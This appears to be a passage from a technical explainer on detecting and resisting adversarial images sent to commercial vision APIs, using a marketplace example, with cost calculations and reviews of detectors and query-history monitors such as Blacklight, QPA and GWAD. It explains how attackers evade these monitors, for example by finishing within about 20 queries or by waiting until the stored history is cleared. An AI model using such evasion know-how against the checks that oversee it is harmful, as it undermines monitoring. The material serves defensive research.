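The detector also flagged nearly all pictures with random noise, which counts as an attack in the study. This could help catch a seller who makes crude changes, which Feature Squeezing detected poorly. But it could also flag honest sellers whose photographs are grainy because of poor light.

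Gao and colleagues' detector looks for traces in the image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make it up. An autoencoder trained on normal images rebuilds the image, and a second network compares the original with the rebuilt version. In the "base" form, the second network is the target model, so an outsider cannot use this form. The "online" form uses a separate pretrained network.

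The online form did better than the base form on CIFAR-10, with an average AUC of up to 83.05% against 78.12%, so an outsider may lose nothing by working without the target's activations. But results varied widely by attacker. The best online version scored about 92% when the adversary had prepared images on ordinary models, but 72.63% and 65.47% when the adversary had used models hardened by training on adversarial examples. The study also defines the task so that the defender can train on examples made from the target model, which the detection company could not do.

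Moitra et al. and Gao et al. both used research datasets and their own networks, so neither study shows what would happen with a commercial service. Because these detectors take only the image as input, they will also flag a noisy picture of a knife that the service has labelled correctly, even though the marketplace would have held that picture anyway.

### The cost of checking a million photographs

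Suppose the marketplace receives a million photographs a month and one in 1,000 is adversarial, ten times the share in the earlier example. The detection company uses a method with a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 980 of the 1,000 adversarial photographs and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000.

There are 10,970 flags in total, so about 9% of them are correct. This share is called the precision. If π is the share of photographs that are adversarial, T the true-positive rate and A the false-positive rate,

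precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)A).

Even a perfect true-positive rate would raise the precision only to 9.1%. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 999 false alarms, and about half of all flags would be correct. A rate of 5%, which Feldsar and colleagues aimed for, would produce 49,950 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

A precision of 9% may still be useful. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per photograph and costs $20 an hour, checking the 10,970 flagged photographs takes 91 hours and costs about $1,830. Checking all million photographs would take more than 8,000 hours. Honest sellers would face some delay, but only on about 1% of their listings.

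The queries cost more than the reviewers. With 19 copies of each photograph, the marketplace makes 20 million calls a month. Its AWS bill rises from $1,000 to $13,200, even though the rate falls to $0.60 per thousand calls above five million. At Google's rates, the bill would be about $22,500. The extra $12,200 at AWS is roughly $12 for every adversarial photograph caught.

| Approach | What the detector must see | Calls per photograph | Monthly bill at AWS's rates |
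|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | Nothing | 1 | $1,000 |
| 19 altered copies | Answers for 20 files | 20 | $13,200 |
| One rebuilt copy, as in MagNet | All probabilities for two files | 2 | $1,800 |
| Surrogate that reads pixels | The service's label | 1, plus about 60,000 to train the surrogate | $1,000, plus about $50 for training |
| Separate vision model | The picture and the open model's responses | 1 | $1,000, plus computing time |
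| Image alone | The picture | 1 | $1,000, plus computing time |

Detection need not take much computing time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector takes 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a million images would take about eight hours. AWS does not return all probabilities, so the marketplace could not run MagNet there today, and the MagNet row shows only what the calls would cost.

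The rate limit could become a problem before the price does. Microsoft limits its paid tier to 20 calls a second, so if each photograph needs 20 calls, the marketplace can check only one photograph a second. It receives one every two or three seconds on average, but would hit the limit on a busy evening unless Microsoft raised it.

The company could reduce both problems by checking photographs in two stages. It might send two altered copies of each photograph, then the other 17 only if at least one answer changes. If 10% of photographs reach the second stage, the total falls to 4.7 million calls and the bill to $3,960. However, this method would catch fewer adversarial photographs. If each copy of an adversarial photograph has a 60% chance of getting a different label, independently of the others, both copies will keep the wrong label 16% of the time, and the other 17 will not be sent. An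 image-only detector could do the first stage for even less, but any adversarial photograph it missed would not reach the second stage.

### When the seller prepares for the detector

All these figures assume a seller who does not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against adversaries who knew about them. Their three types of adversary match the levels of knowledge described earlier: unaware, aware and fully informed.

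Even against an unaware adversary, six of the ten methods were much less effective than originally reported when the classifier misclassified the images with high confidence instead of only narrowly. Adversaries of the other two types defeated all ten. Carlini and Wagner let the detector flag half of all clean images, a demanding standard for an attack, and still reduced it to guessing. They estimate that a real defender would need a false-positive rate well below 1%.

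Defeating the detectors seldom required a much more visible change to the image. On CIFAR-10, defeating six of the ten methods required no more change than fooling the classifier alone did, and the best method roughly doubled the change required. One of those six blurred the image before classifying it. But even the adversary who lacked the detector's settings had full access to the classifier. The seller can only send queries, so the results do not show how easily a seller could defeat the detectors.

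The newer detectors have done somewhat better. Feldsar and colleagues gave their adversary the target network and a description of the detector, but not the trained detector or its training data. The adversary had to build a similar detector from similar pictures and practise on that. On MNIST, Prediction Deviation still caught 74.26% of the resulting images, but Distance Deviation caught only 16.83%, down from about 92%. Feldsar and colleagues say that their detection rates do not fall significantly, but this is hard to accept for Distance Deviation. Confidence Drop did best, at 89.11%, but its strongest version needs the network's activations, not just its answers.

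Evading the detector also took more queries. On MNIST, the average rose from 51 without a detector to 425 with Prediction Deviation and 1,181 with Distance Deviation. If the seller sent all of these queries to AWS, they would cost 43 cents and $1.18 respectively, too little to deter anyone.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that their detector averaged an AUC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another photograph collection, against attacks that took the detector into account. The best older detector in the same test scored 69.3% and 75.2%. Their detector had averaged about 99% on both collections in the standard tests, which used the same three attacks and a nearly identical model. By the rough conversion above, an AUC of 79.3% corresponds to catching 12% of adversarial images with a false-positive rate of 1%. The marketplace would catch about 120 of its 1,000 adversarial photographs,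 and about 99% of its flags would be false.

The seller can buy the same answers as the company, a further difficulty for detection from answers alone that a provider's own detector does not share. If the company compares 19 altered copies of each photograph, a seller who knows or guesses the transformations can run the same check before uploading. The attack by Liu and colleagues needed about 20 queries per picture. Checking every attempt against 19 copies would raise that to about 400 queries, which would cost about 40 cents, and probably more because fewer attempts would succeed. The company's main advantage is what the seller does not know, such as the transformations, the threshold and the marketplace's past listings. Choosing the transformations at random for each photograph would help, though a picture that keeps the wrong label under every likely transformation would still get through.

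Theory also gives reason to doubt any claim that a detector catches everything. Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. A classifier and a detector together handle every change up to size ε if they accept the clean picture x and label it correctly, and either flag or correctly label any altered version within distance ε.

One can then build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2 without a separate detector. Given a picture x′, it searches all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. If x′ is within ε/2 of the clean picture x, the search must succeed, because x itself is in range. Whatever picture it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is correct.

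The search could take an impossibly long time, so it is not a practical way to build a classifier, and the theorem does not prove that detection is impossible. But a detector that stopped every change of up to 8 out of 255 would imply that a classifier exists that can withstand every change of up to 4. Researchers have found such classifiers very hard to build, so a claim to have built such a detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built the classifier. Catching 98% of the images from a fixed list of attacks is a much weaker claim, and the theorem does not rule it out.

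### When the provider changes the model

A provider can replace its model without telling anyone, and the web address, price and list of labels may stay the same. Moitra and colleagues point out that a detector tied to one classifier needs retraining when that classifier changes, but someone running a detector from outside the service may not know that the model has changed.

The threshold is the main problem for a method that compares altered copies. Suppose the scores of clean photographs follow a bell curve and the company has set the threshold so that 1% exceed it. If the new model is slightly more sensitive to blurring and every score rises by half a standard deviation, 3.4% of clean photographs will exceed the same threshold, and false alarms will rise from 9,990 to about 34,000 a month. A fall of half a standard deviation is easier to miss, because only 0.2% of clean photographs will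 exceed the threshold and the reviewers will have less to do, but the detector will also let more adversarial photographs through.

A surrogate goes out of date differently, because it learned the old model's answers. Suppose an update changes the top label of 3% of clean photographs, perhaps because the provider corrected old mistakes. Prediction Deviation could then raise up to 30,000 more false alarms a month, many of them on pictures that the service now labels better.

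Image-only detectors give the same pictures the same scores when the service changes its model, so their false-positive rate should not change. Their true-positive rate can change, because the new model has different weaknesses and sellers will alter their pictures differently. Feldsar and colleagues tested one such detector, PixelDefend, against attacks on two handwritten-digit networks. It caught 98.38% of adversarial images aimed at one network and 79.96% of those aimed at the other.

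The company can check for updates to the service by sending it the same pictures every day. If the answers change, something on the provider's side has probably changed, whereas a sudden rise in flags among new listings could also come from an attack or a new fashion for unusual lamps. Sending 500 pictures a day would cost about $12 a month at AWS's rates. If the provider permits it, the set should include altered pictures of banned goods as well as ordinary photographs, since the true-positive rate can't be measured from ordinary photographs.

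After an update, the company can reset its threshold using new listings. The marketplace receives about 33,000 photographs a day, nearly all of them clean, so the company can flag the top 1% of scores without first having people check which photographs are clean. In the example above, this would give a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. The number of flags would return to normal within a day or so, but the company would need the altered test pictures to check whether the detector still caught the right ones.

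## Making predictions robust through queries

A flag gives the marketplace a reason to distrust a label but doesn't supply the correct one. An outsider can sometimes find it with queries alone. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) considers two defenders who want reliable answers from a classifier they will not retrain. The provider has full access to the model and can compute gradients through it. A user of a public vision service, like the marketplace, can only send queries, which the paper considers the more realistic case.

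### Voting on noisy copies

Their method, denoised smoothing, has four steps:

1. Add random noise to every colour value of the photograph. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Remove as much of the noise as possible with a denoiser, a separate network that the defender runs.
3. Send the cleaned copy to the service and record its top label.
4. Repeat with fresh noise many times and return the label that wins the most votes.

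The procedure resembles detection by comparing altered copies, but it returns the majority label instead of the service's original answer. Without step 2 it is ordinary randomized smoothing, which works badly on a classifier that wasn't trained on noisy pictures. If colour values run from 0 to 1, noise with a σ of 0.25 typically changes them by about 64 on the 0–255 scale, which makes a photograph very grainy.

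The defender can train the denoiser without querying the target model. One method minimises the squared difference between clean pictures and their denoised copies. Another adjusts the denoiser until a surrogate model, which can be a public network, gives the denoised copy the same label as the clean picture. The second method leaves strange artefacts but generally produces better results. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues needed only one surrogate to fine-tune a denoiser trained with the first method.

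The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added, so it does not matter whether it also removes the seller's alteration. Defences that try to remove the alteration itself depend much more on the adversary not knowing about them. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a 2026 study of web-shop page images, an attack designed to counter the defence removed most of the protection that JPEG compression or added noise had given against an attacker unaware of it.

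### What the guarantee covers

Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy, denoised copy receives the winning label. If p is above one half, the majority label stays the same for every picture within a Euclidean distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the one the defender tested. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R about 0.32.

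The formula works because moving a picture by a distance r moves its cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.1 can reduce it from 90% to 81%, and no other label can win until the move reaches 0.32, where the share can fall to 50%. A larger σ increases R for a given p, but p usually falls because the service has to classify noisier pictures.

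The proof treats the denoiser and the service as one function and makes no assumptions about either, so the provider's hidden rescaling does not invalidate the certificate. The certificate applies only to the version of the model that answered the queries and does not carry over to an updated one.

The radius is small for a photograph. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in research, has 150,528 colour values. Raising each value by one step out of 255 moves the picture a distance of 1.52, nearly five times the example's radius. Turning one black pixel white moves it by 1.73. The attacks by Liu and colleagues on commercial services could change every value by up to 5% of its range, a distance of up to 19.4. The majority vote may still classify such a picture correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

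The certificate also does not show that the label is correct. The marketplace has only the photograph the seller uploaded, so it must calculate R around that photograph. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that this radius also covers the original if the alteration was small enough. If the method certifies "bottle opener" for the altered flick knife with R = 0.32, then either the seller's alteration was larger than 0.32 or the method would have called the unaltered knife a bottle opener too. A seller can therefore get a wrong label certified by making a large enough change.

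The marketplace only needs to know whether a label is banned, so it can improve its chances of a useful certificate by counting votes for "banned" instead of votes for each label. If 40% of copies come back as "knife", 35% as "blade" and 25% as "bottle opener", no label has a majority, but the two banned labels, "knife" and "blade", together have 75% of the votes. With 10,000 copies, that would certify "banned" within a radius of about 0.16.

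### Tests on commercial services and the cost of certainty

Salman and colleagues first tested the method on research networks. They measured certified accuracy, the share of pictures that receive the right label with a radius above a given size. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of about 0.5, certified accuracy was 4% without a denoiser, 31% with query access and 33% with full access. The gap between query and full access was larger on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, with certified accuracy of 45% and 56% respectively. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures from the start reached 52% in the ImageNet test, so leaving the classifier unchanged lowers certified accuracy even with full access. At the noise level used for that test, the query-access version labelled only 56% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly.

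They then tested Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai on 100 random ImageNet pictures, using 100 noisy copies of each (σ = 0.25) and taking the highest-ranked label as each service's answer. On all four services, both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than noise alone, and the kind trained with a surrogate was generally better. They plot these gains as curves without giving percentages, and 100 pictures is a small sample. Still, the results are direct evidence that the method works on models whose design the defender does not know.

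The budget allowed only 100 copies, which limits the radius R because p is a lower bound, not the observed share of votes. At 99.9% confidence, at least 99 of the 100 copies must agree for p to exceed 0.9. Even if all 100 agree, p is only 0.933 and R is 0.375. The largest possible R is about 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.80 with 10,000, so a hundred times as many queries roughly doubles it.

For their research networks, Salman and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the label and 10,000 more to estimate p. One certified answer on that scale takes

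100 + 10,000 = 10,100 calls,

which cost $10.10 at AWS's entry price. At Microsoft's limit of 20 calls a second, the answer would take more than eight minutes. For a million photographs a month, the marketplace would make 10.1 billion calls and pay millions of dollars, even with volume discounts.

The marketplace could use the method only on flagged photographs. In the earlier example with 10,970 flags a month, sending 100 copies of each would add about 1.1 million calls and less than $900 to the AWS bill, about half the cost of human review. But a reviewer would recognise the knife, whereas the smoothed service might not. Choosing smoothing over human review makes more sense for a customer that has to answer automatically.

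### Repairing the picture with a surrogate's help

Once set up, the data-free defence by Nayak and colleagues needs only one query per photograph. The defender first trains a surrogate on the target model's outputs for synthetic pictures, because the provider's training data is unavailable. The defence then splits each incoming picture into coarse content and fine detail, where attacks do most of their damage, and keeps only the strongest part of the detail (16% on CIFAR-10). Before the picture goes to the service, a second network, trained with the surrogate, restores some of the lost detail.

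On CIFAR-10, they measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracy rose from 11.65% to 50.63% when the attacker's surrogate was a reduced version of AlexNet, and from 8.55% to 40.56% when it was AlexNet itself, the same design as the target. The test was fairly demanding in one respect, since the attacker used the defender's own technique to copy the target and defence together. But the attacker prepared images only on that copy, whereas Liu and colleagues' attacker would also refine them with queries to the target.

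There is no certificate, and roughly half the altered pictures or more still fooled the model. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.58% to 73.77%. If a share π of pictures is adversarial, the first gain outweighs this loss only when

38.98π > 8.81(1 − π),

or when π is above 18%. For the second gain, the threshold is about 22%. The marketplace's share is far lower, at one in 1,000 or fewer, and even among its flagged photographs only about 9% were adversarial. A missed knife may cost more than a mislabelled lamp, which lowers the threshold, but applying this defence to every photograph would be hard to justify.

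### Replacing the service with a certified substitute

The 2024 universal defence by Li and colleagues moves the vote from the service to the defender's own machines. The defender queries the target model, trains a substitute to reproduce its answers, and applies randomized smoothing to the substitute. The defender can then make thousands of noisy copies of an image without paying for each one.

To train the substitutes, Li and colleagues used up to 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 2 million each for handwritten digits and house numbers. Twenty million calls would cost $13,200 at AWS's rates, no more than the price of about 2,000 certified answers bought directly at the volume rate. The substitute for a ResNet-34 reached 93.01% accuracy, compared with the target's 93.15%. When the defender had only similar pictures from a slightly different collection, the substitute reached 89.07%.

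At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the certified substitute was 64.28% accurate, compared with 65.20% for smoothing applied directly to the target and 12.65% for an earlier query-only defence. These are research models with ten classes, and the substitute learned from logits, which commercial services do not provide. The certificate also covers only the substitute's answers, not the provider's.

The claim to cover every kind of distance is weaker. Li and colleagues report 55.26% certified accuracy against changes of up to 0.75 in every colour value. If those values run from 0 to 1, that cannot be right. Plain grey lies within 0.5 of every picture, so two certified pictures with different labels would require grey to have both labels. The paper may use another scale, but its attack tests also cast doubt on the claim. In most of them, attacks that limited the largest change to any colour value succeeded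 nearly every time, and Li and colleagues concede that the defence performs poorly against such attacks.

### Is a defensive substitute a forbidden copy?

In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, the defender copies the target model with the same technique as the attacker, and a provider that sees only the queries cannot easily tell their purposes apart. If the provider answered suspected model thieves with random labels, as D-ADD does, it would spoil the defender's copy as well as the attacker's.

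Li and colleagues describe their method as preserving privacy, and in one sense it does. An attack to determine whether a picture was in the training data was right about 57% of the time on the target and 52% on the substitute. But the provider also wants to protect its model's capabilities, and a substitute with accuracy within a fraction of a point of the target's reproduces them. In Raj and Varma's experiments, the defender used 4,000 times as many queries as the thief.

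Nayak and colleagues' surrogate is easier to justify under terms that forbid a competing service, because the provider still labels every picture for a fee. Li and colleagues' substitute can answer in the provider's place, though they also test a more limited use in which the substitute only filters pictures and the target labels those that pass. Either design needs the provider's permission to be safe.

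Denoised smoothing avoids most of this problem because the denoiser can learn from public pictures and networks. Li and colleagues object that it is not a true query-only defence, since using surrogate networks assumes some knowledge of the target. The tests on four commercial services weaken that objection, though they used ImageNet pictures, which may suit surrogates trained on ImageNet better than sellers' photographs would.

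### Cheaper certificates

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, so the defender no longer has to train one. *Beyond Classification* (2025) evaluates this approach on other tasks, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its own classifiers on it. However, the denoised pictures can differ from the clean ones the classifier learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that denoising in several steps is slower and lets errors accumulate. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still certifies predictions only against small changes and reduces accuracy on legitimate pictures.

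Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of calls instead. Their method, ProxC, first calculates full certificates for 200 to 500 past pictures, at 2,000 calls each, and uses the results to set a threshold on the confidence score of a single noisy copy. For each new picture, ProxC uses 50 noisy copies to choose the label and one more to determine whether to certify it, which reduces the total from 2,000 calls to 51. A million photographs would cost at most $31,800 a month at AWS's rates, plus $400 to $1,000 for the preparation.

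On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.06% of images and ProxC certified 56.11%. Another version, which calculates the full certificate whenever the quick check fails, certified 72.35% with an average of 829 calls.

| Defence | Calls to prepare | Calls per photograph | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | None | 10,100, or 100 for a small radius | This picture's majority label is stable within R, with high confidence |
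| Nayak and colleagues | Enough to train a surrogate | 1 | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | 2–20 million | None, or 1 if the substitute only filters | The substitute's label is stable within a radius |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | 400,000–1,000,000 | 51 | A limit on the average rate of wrong approvals |

ProxC's guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover each picture individually. It limits the expected share of pictures that the method approves even though an alteration has changed their label. The limit was 5% in the main tests, and the measured rate was 2.29% at a radius of 0.14. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can be higher in rare classes.

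This is a serious gap for the marketplace, where sellers have a reason to disguise only banned goods. If 1% of photographs show such goods, the method could wrongly approve all of them and stay within the 5% limit. The marketplace could apply the limit to banned goods alone by setting the threshold on past photographs of them. But it would have only photographs of goods that somebody had caught, and the goods that slipped through might look different.

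## Detection by the provider, who sees every query

The detection company has to judge each photograph largely in isolation. A provider that does the detection itself can also examine earlier queries, which will include many unfinished versions of the image if the attacker refined it on the provider's service.

The provider receives every customer's queries and knows which account sent each one and when. It has all the class probabilities, the internal features and the weights, and it knows how its software rescales an upload.

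However, the provider does not know what the marketplace bans or which seller uploaded a picture. It may also have little reason to report what it finds, because an alarm would show a paying customer that the model can be fooled, which the customer might never have discovered. The provider could well prefer to close the attacker's account and say nothing, unless it hoped to win business by advertising its security.

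### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting the making of an adversarial example instead of the example itself. Stateful detection keeps a history of queries and compares each new one with it. Their version keeps a separate history for each account:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the new picture into 256 numbers.
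2. The detector measures the Euclidean distance between these numbers and those of the account's earlier pictures.
3. It averages the distances to the 50 nearest pictures.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the provider closes the account. Otherwise it adds the new picture's numbers to the history.

Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, because shifting a photograph slightly can change most of its pixels even though a person would call it the same picture. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to place a picture close to its shifted, rotated or brightened copies and far from other pictures. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would raise an alarm if a customer sent them all in random order.

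A detector that stores past queries caught two attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier practically every time it could. Both attacks sought a particular wrong label. The boundary attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. NES, which estimates gradients from noisy copies of an image, took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. The detector needs 50 stored pictures before it can raise an alarm and clears its history after each one, so it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries. Dividing the query counts by 51 gives almost exactly the reported numbers of alarms.

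Both attacks still succeeded every time, but detection makes them more expensive because the attacker needs a new account after each alarm. Chen and colleagues assume that accounts cost something to open, perhaps because each needs a valid credit card or phone number. They estimate that if the provider stored each account's last 10,000 queries, an attacker who wanted to keep a single account would pay about $1,500 per adversarial image instead of $20.

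Storing encodings of a customer's queries costs the provider very little. Google's rate limit at the time was 1,800 queries a minute, so a customer could send 10.8 million pictures in 100 hours. Their encodings would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost at most $0.14 a month to store.

The rule about closing accounts would not suit the marketplace, which sends about 33,000 photographs a day from one account. A false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean 33 false alarms a day, and the first might get the account closed within an hour or so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

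### Fingerprints shared across accounts

An attacker with many accounts can switch to another after each alarm and continue. In an example from *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), the older method, which checks each account separately, rejected only six of such an attacker's 328 queries. Putting every customer's queries into one history would solve this, but with a million stored pictures the older method took 12 seconds to check each new one.

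Blacklight replaces the encoder with a fingerprint that a computer can look up quickly. It rounds the picture's colour values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear, and puts them in one row. It then moves a window along the row one value at a time and computes a hash at each position, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A 32 × 32 pixel picture has 3,072 colour values and, with a window of 20, produces 3,053 hashes. Blacklight keeps the 50 highest as the fingerprint. Secret random values in the rounding and hashing make it hard for an outsider to predict which hashes it will keep.

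If more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any earlier picture, from any account, the provider refuses to answer. It does not close the account, so an honest customer who triggers a false alarm loses one label. The marketplace would have to allow for refusals, because software that publishes every photograph without a banned label would also publish one that received no label.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on models for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected all of the attacks, usually after two to eight queries. It flagged more than 96% of the attack queries, except in the boundary attack, where it flagged about 64% on three of the four datasets. When the provider refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

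The false-positive rate was below 0.1% on the four test collections and 0.37% on a million ImageNet training pictures. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes. Checking a CIFAR-10 picture against that many took 4–8 milliseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds to classify it.

The test data closest to marketplace traffic were Flickr photographs, 80,000 for each of 20 search words. The false-positive rate averaged 0.37% and ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". But Li, Shan and colleagues had already removed identical pictures, about 1,000 per search word and 3,298 for "toaster". A marketplace receives many identical pictures, because sellers relist unsold goods and reuse manufacturers' photographs. The provider could return the stored label for an exact duplicate, but a copy saved again with slightly different compression would no longer match exactly and might well raise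 an alarm.

### Patterns across many queries

Adaptive attackers have since defeated several published systems, including Blacklight. Three later systems track how a whole series of queries develops, which is harder to disguise than similarity between two images.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. An attacker typically sends many variants of a picture, changes the picture slightly, and sends variants of the new version, so the links grow into a large tree. Ordinary pictures mostly stay separate or form small groups. QPA adds up the similarities in each group and picks out the groups with unusually high totals. If one of these groups has more than 15 pictures, a neural network then examines its shape.

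The tests of QPA and Blacklight covered six attacks on four image collections, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. QPA flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of ordinary ones on average, while Blacklight flagged 71% and 0.77%. Adaptive attackers succeeded 4.08% of the time against QPA and 77.63% against Blacklight. However, QPA's neural network was trained on examples of the same six attacks, so it might do worse against a new one.

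Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examine the changes between successive queries. Their system, GWAD, subtracts each picture from the next and calculates the cosine of the angle between one change and the one after it. Suppose an attacker adds fresh random noise u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same picture. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so if that length is r,

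cosine ≈ −r² / (√2r · √2r) = −0.5.

Many values very close to −0.5 therefore suggest an attack of this kind, while ordinary pictures give widely scattered values. Other attacks produce peaks at other values. GWAD sorts the latest 256 values into a histogram, and a small neural network classifies the histogram.

GWAD detected six attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models at least 99.42% of the time. It also detected two attacks absent from its training data, and four kinds of adaptive attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. Its false-positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.03% on ImageNet, but 17.99% on nearly identical film frames, not much better than Blacklight's 25.47%.

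GWAD also depends on attack queries arriving close together. When 100 ordinary pictures arrived for every ten attack queries, it detected almost no attacks. The marketplace's account unintentionally produces a similar mix all day. Park and colleagues added a screening step that discards pictures unlike any of the previous 100, and the detection rate rose above 99.2%.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026), the newest of the three, describes a detector that tracks the service's confidence scores over time. The detector first collects groups of at least 15 similar pictures. It then takes the label of the first picture in a group and tests whether the service's confidence in that label at one query is related to its confidence at earlier ones. An attacker chooses each query based on previous answers, so the scores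 tend to drift, whereas scores for frames from a fixed camera should go up and down without a trend.

Lee and colleagues inserted the first 50 queries of each of five attacks into ordinary traffic that included 2,000 camera stills. On CIFAR-10, their detector found all the attack queries and raised no false alarms. On ImageNet, it found at least 98% of each attack's queries, and its false-positive rate averaged 6%. That rate reached 9% in the test with the boundary attack, although the abstract gives 6% as the maximum. Blacklight, at its default settings, had average false-positive rates of 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, mostly because of the stills.

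The stills were in random order, which would have removed any trend in their scores. A second test used successive stills, and none of the 100 sequences for each collection raised a false alarm. A camera pointed at a street as daylight fades might still produce a trend.

| System | What it compares | Attacks tested | Queries before an alarm | False alarms on ordinary pictures | False alarms on video frames |
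|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-account detection (2019) | Encoded pictures from one account | 2, plus variants | At least 51 | 0.1%, by design | Not reported |
| Blacklight (2022) | Fingerprints from all accounts | 8 | Usually 2–8 | Under 0.1% to 0.37% | 1.74% |
| QPA (2024) | Groups of linked queries | 6 | About 20 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| GWAD (2025) | Changes between successive queries | 8 | Up to about 258 to fill the histogram | 0–0.03% | 17.99% |
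| Score trends (2026) | Similar pictures, then their scores | 5 | About 20 on CIFAR-10, 45 on ImageNet | 0–9%, with stills in the traffic | None in 200 sequences |

The video tests used different footage, so the last column is only a rough guide. Results can differ greatly even within one video collection. Blacklight's 1.74% comes from the YouTube Faces collection with identical frames removed. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it on every frame of 100 videos from the same collection, Blacklight flagged 31.68%.

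Blacklight's detection rates also vary between studies. For the boundary attack on CIFAR-10, it flagged 64% of queries in its own study, 21% in the QPA study, 24% in the GWAD study and 100% in the 2026 study. For SurFree, another attack that uses only hard labels, the first three studies found 97%, 7% and 99%. The original tests required a particular wrong label, but the QPA and GWAD tests of SurFree both accepted any wrong label, so this cannot explain the difference between 7% and 99%. A provider would need to test Blacklight on its own traffic.

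### Short attacks and attacks without queries

The later systems gain accuracy by waiting for a pattern to develop, but attacks have become short enough to finish before it does. Liu and colleagues needed about 20 queries on average to fool commercial services. The per-account method cannot raise an alarm before the 51st query. By the 20th query, attack queries would make up about 8% of GWAD's histogram, roughly the share at which GWAD failed without screening. QPA and the 2026 detector would raise their first alarm at about the time the attack ended, or later.

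Li, Zhang and colleagues saw this in their own tests, where adaptive attackers did best against QPA on CIFAR-10. Two attacks succeeded there 18% and 20% of the time because they sometimes needed fewer than ten queries. The provider could lower QPA's minimum group size, but QPA was less precise with a lower minimum. Blacklight is fast enough, but it never detected the versions of Liu and colleagues' attack that were adapted to it.

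If an adversary prepares a photograph on a surrogate model and sends it once, the provider has no series of queries to detect. Chen and colleagues say that their method cannot catch this attack, and suggest that the provider also retrain its model on adversarial examples from several other models. Only the provider could do this. On CIFAR-10, retraining reduced the success of one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4% and of another from 59.1% to 16.4%. It also raised the model's error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. When that loss is weighed against the larger of the two gains, as for the defences in the previous section, retraining improves overall accuracy only if more than about 10% of pictures are adversarial.

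A seller can also defeat a monitor by waiting. The finished photograph should resemble the versions the seller tried earlier, so a history shared across accounts could connect the marketplace's query with those earlier versions. But Blacklight is designed for the provider to clear the history every day or two, and QPA clears it every 24 hours. If the seller waits a month to upload the photograph, the earlier queries will no longer be in the history.

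The provider could keep the fingerprints for longer. Li, Shan and colleagues cite a load of 300 million images a day on Facebook's moderation systems. At 2 gigabytes per million images, the fingerprints would take up 600 gigabytes a day, or 18 terabytes a month, which a cloud company could easily store. Searching them quickly would be harder, and a longer history would probably cause more accidental matches. Even with a longer history, Blacklight would probably miss the connection if the marketplace shrank the photograph before forwarding it, because the rows of pixels would no longer line up.

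### Signs of monitoring at commercial services

All five studies used research models and public image collections, so they do not show how well stateful detection would work on a provider's real traffic. Tests of commercial services offer indirect evidence of whether providers use it. Liu and colleagues fooled Google's labelling service on every picture at their 5% limit, although Blacklight usually detected the standard versions of their attack. If Google had been refusing queries using a similar method, it should have blocked many of these attempts. Google may still have recorded the queries for later review.

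At least one AI company, Anthropic, looks for patterns across accounts. It could hardly have connected the thousands of fraudulent accounts in the campaign against Claude by examining each one alone, though that campaign left much more evidence than 20 versions of a knife image would.

### Combining the two detectors

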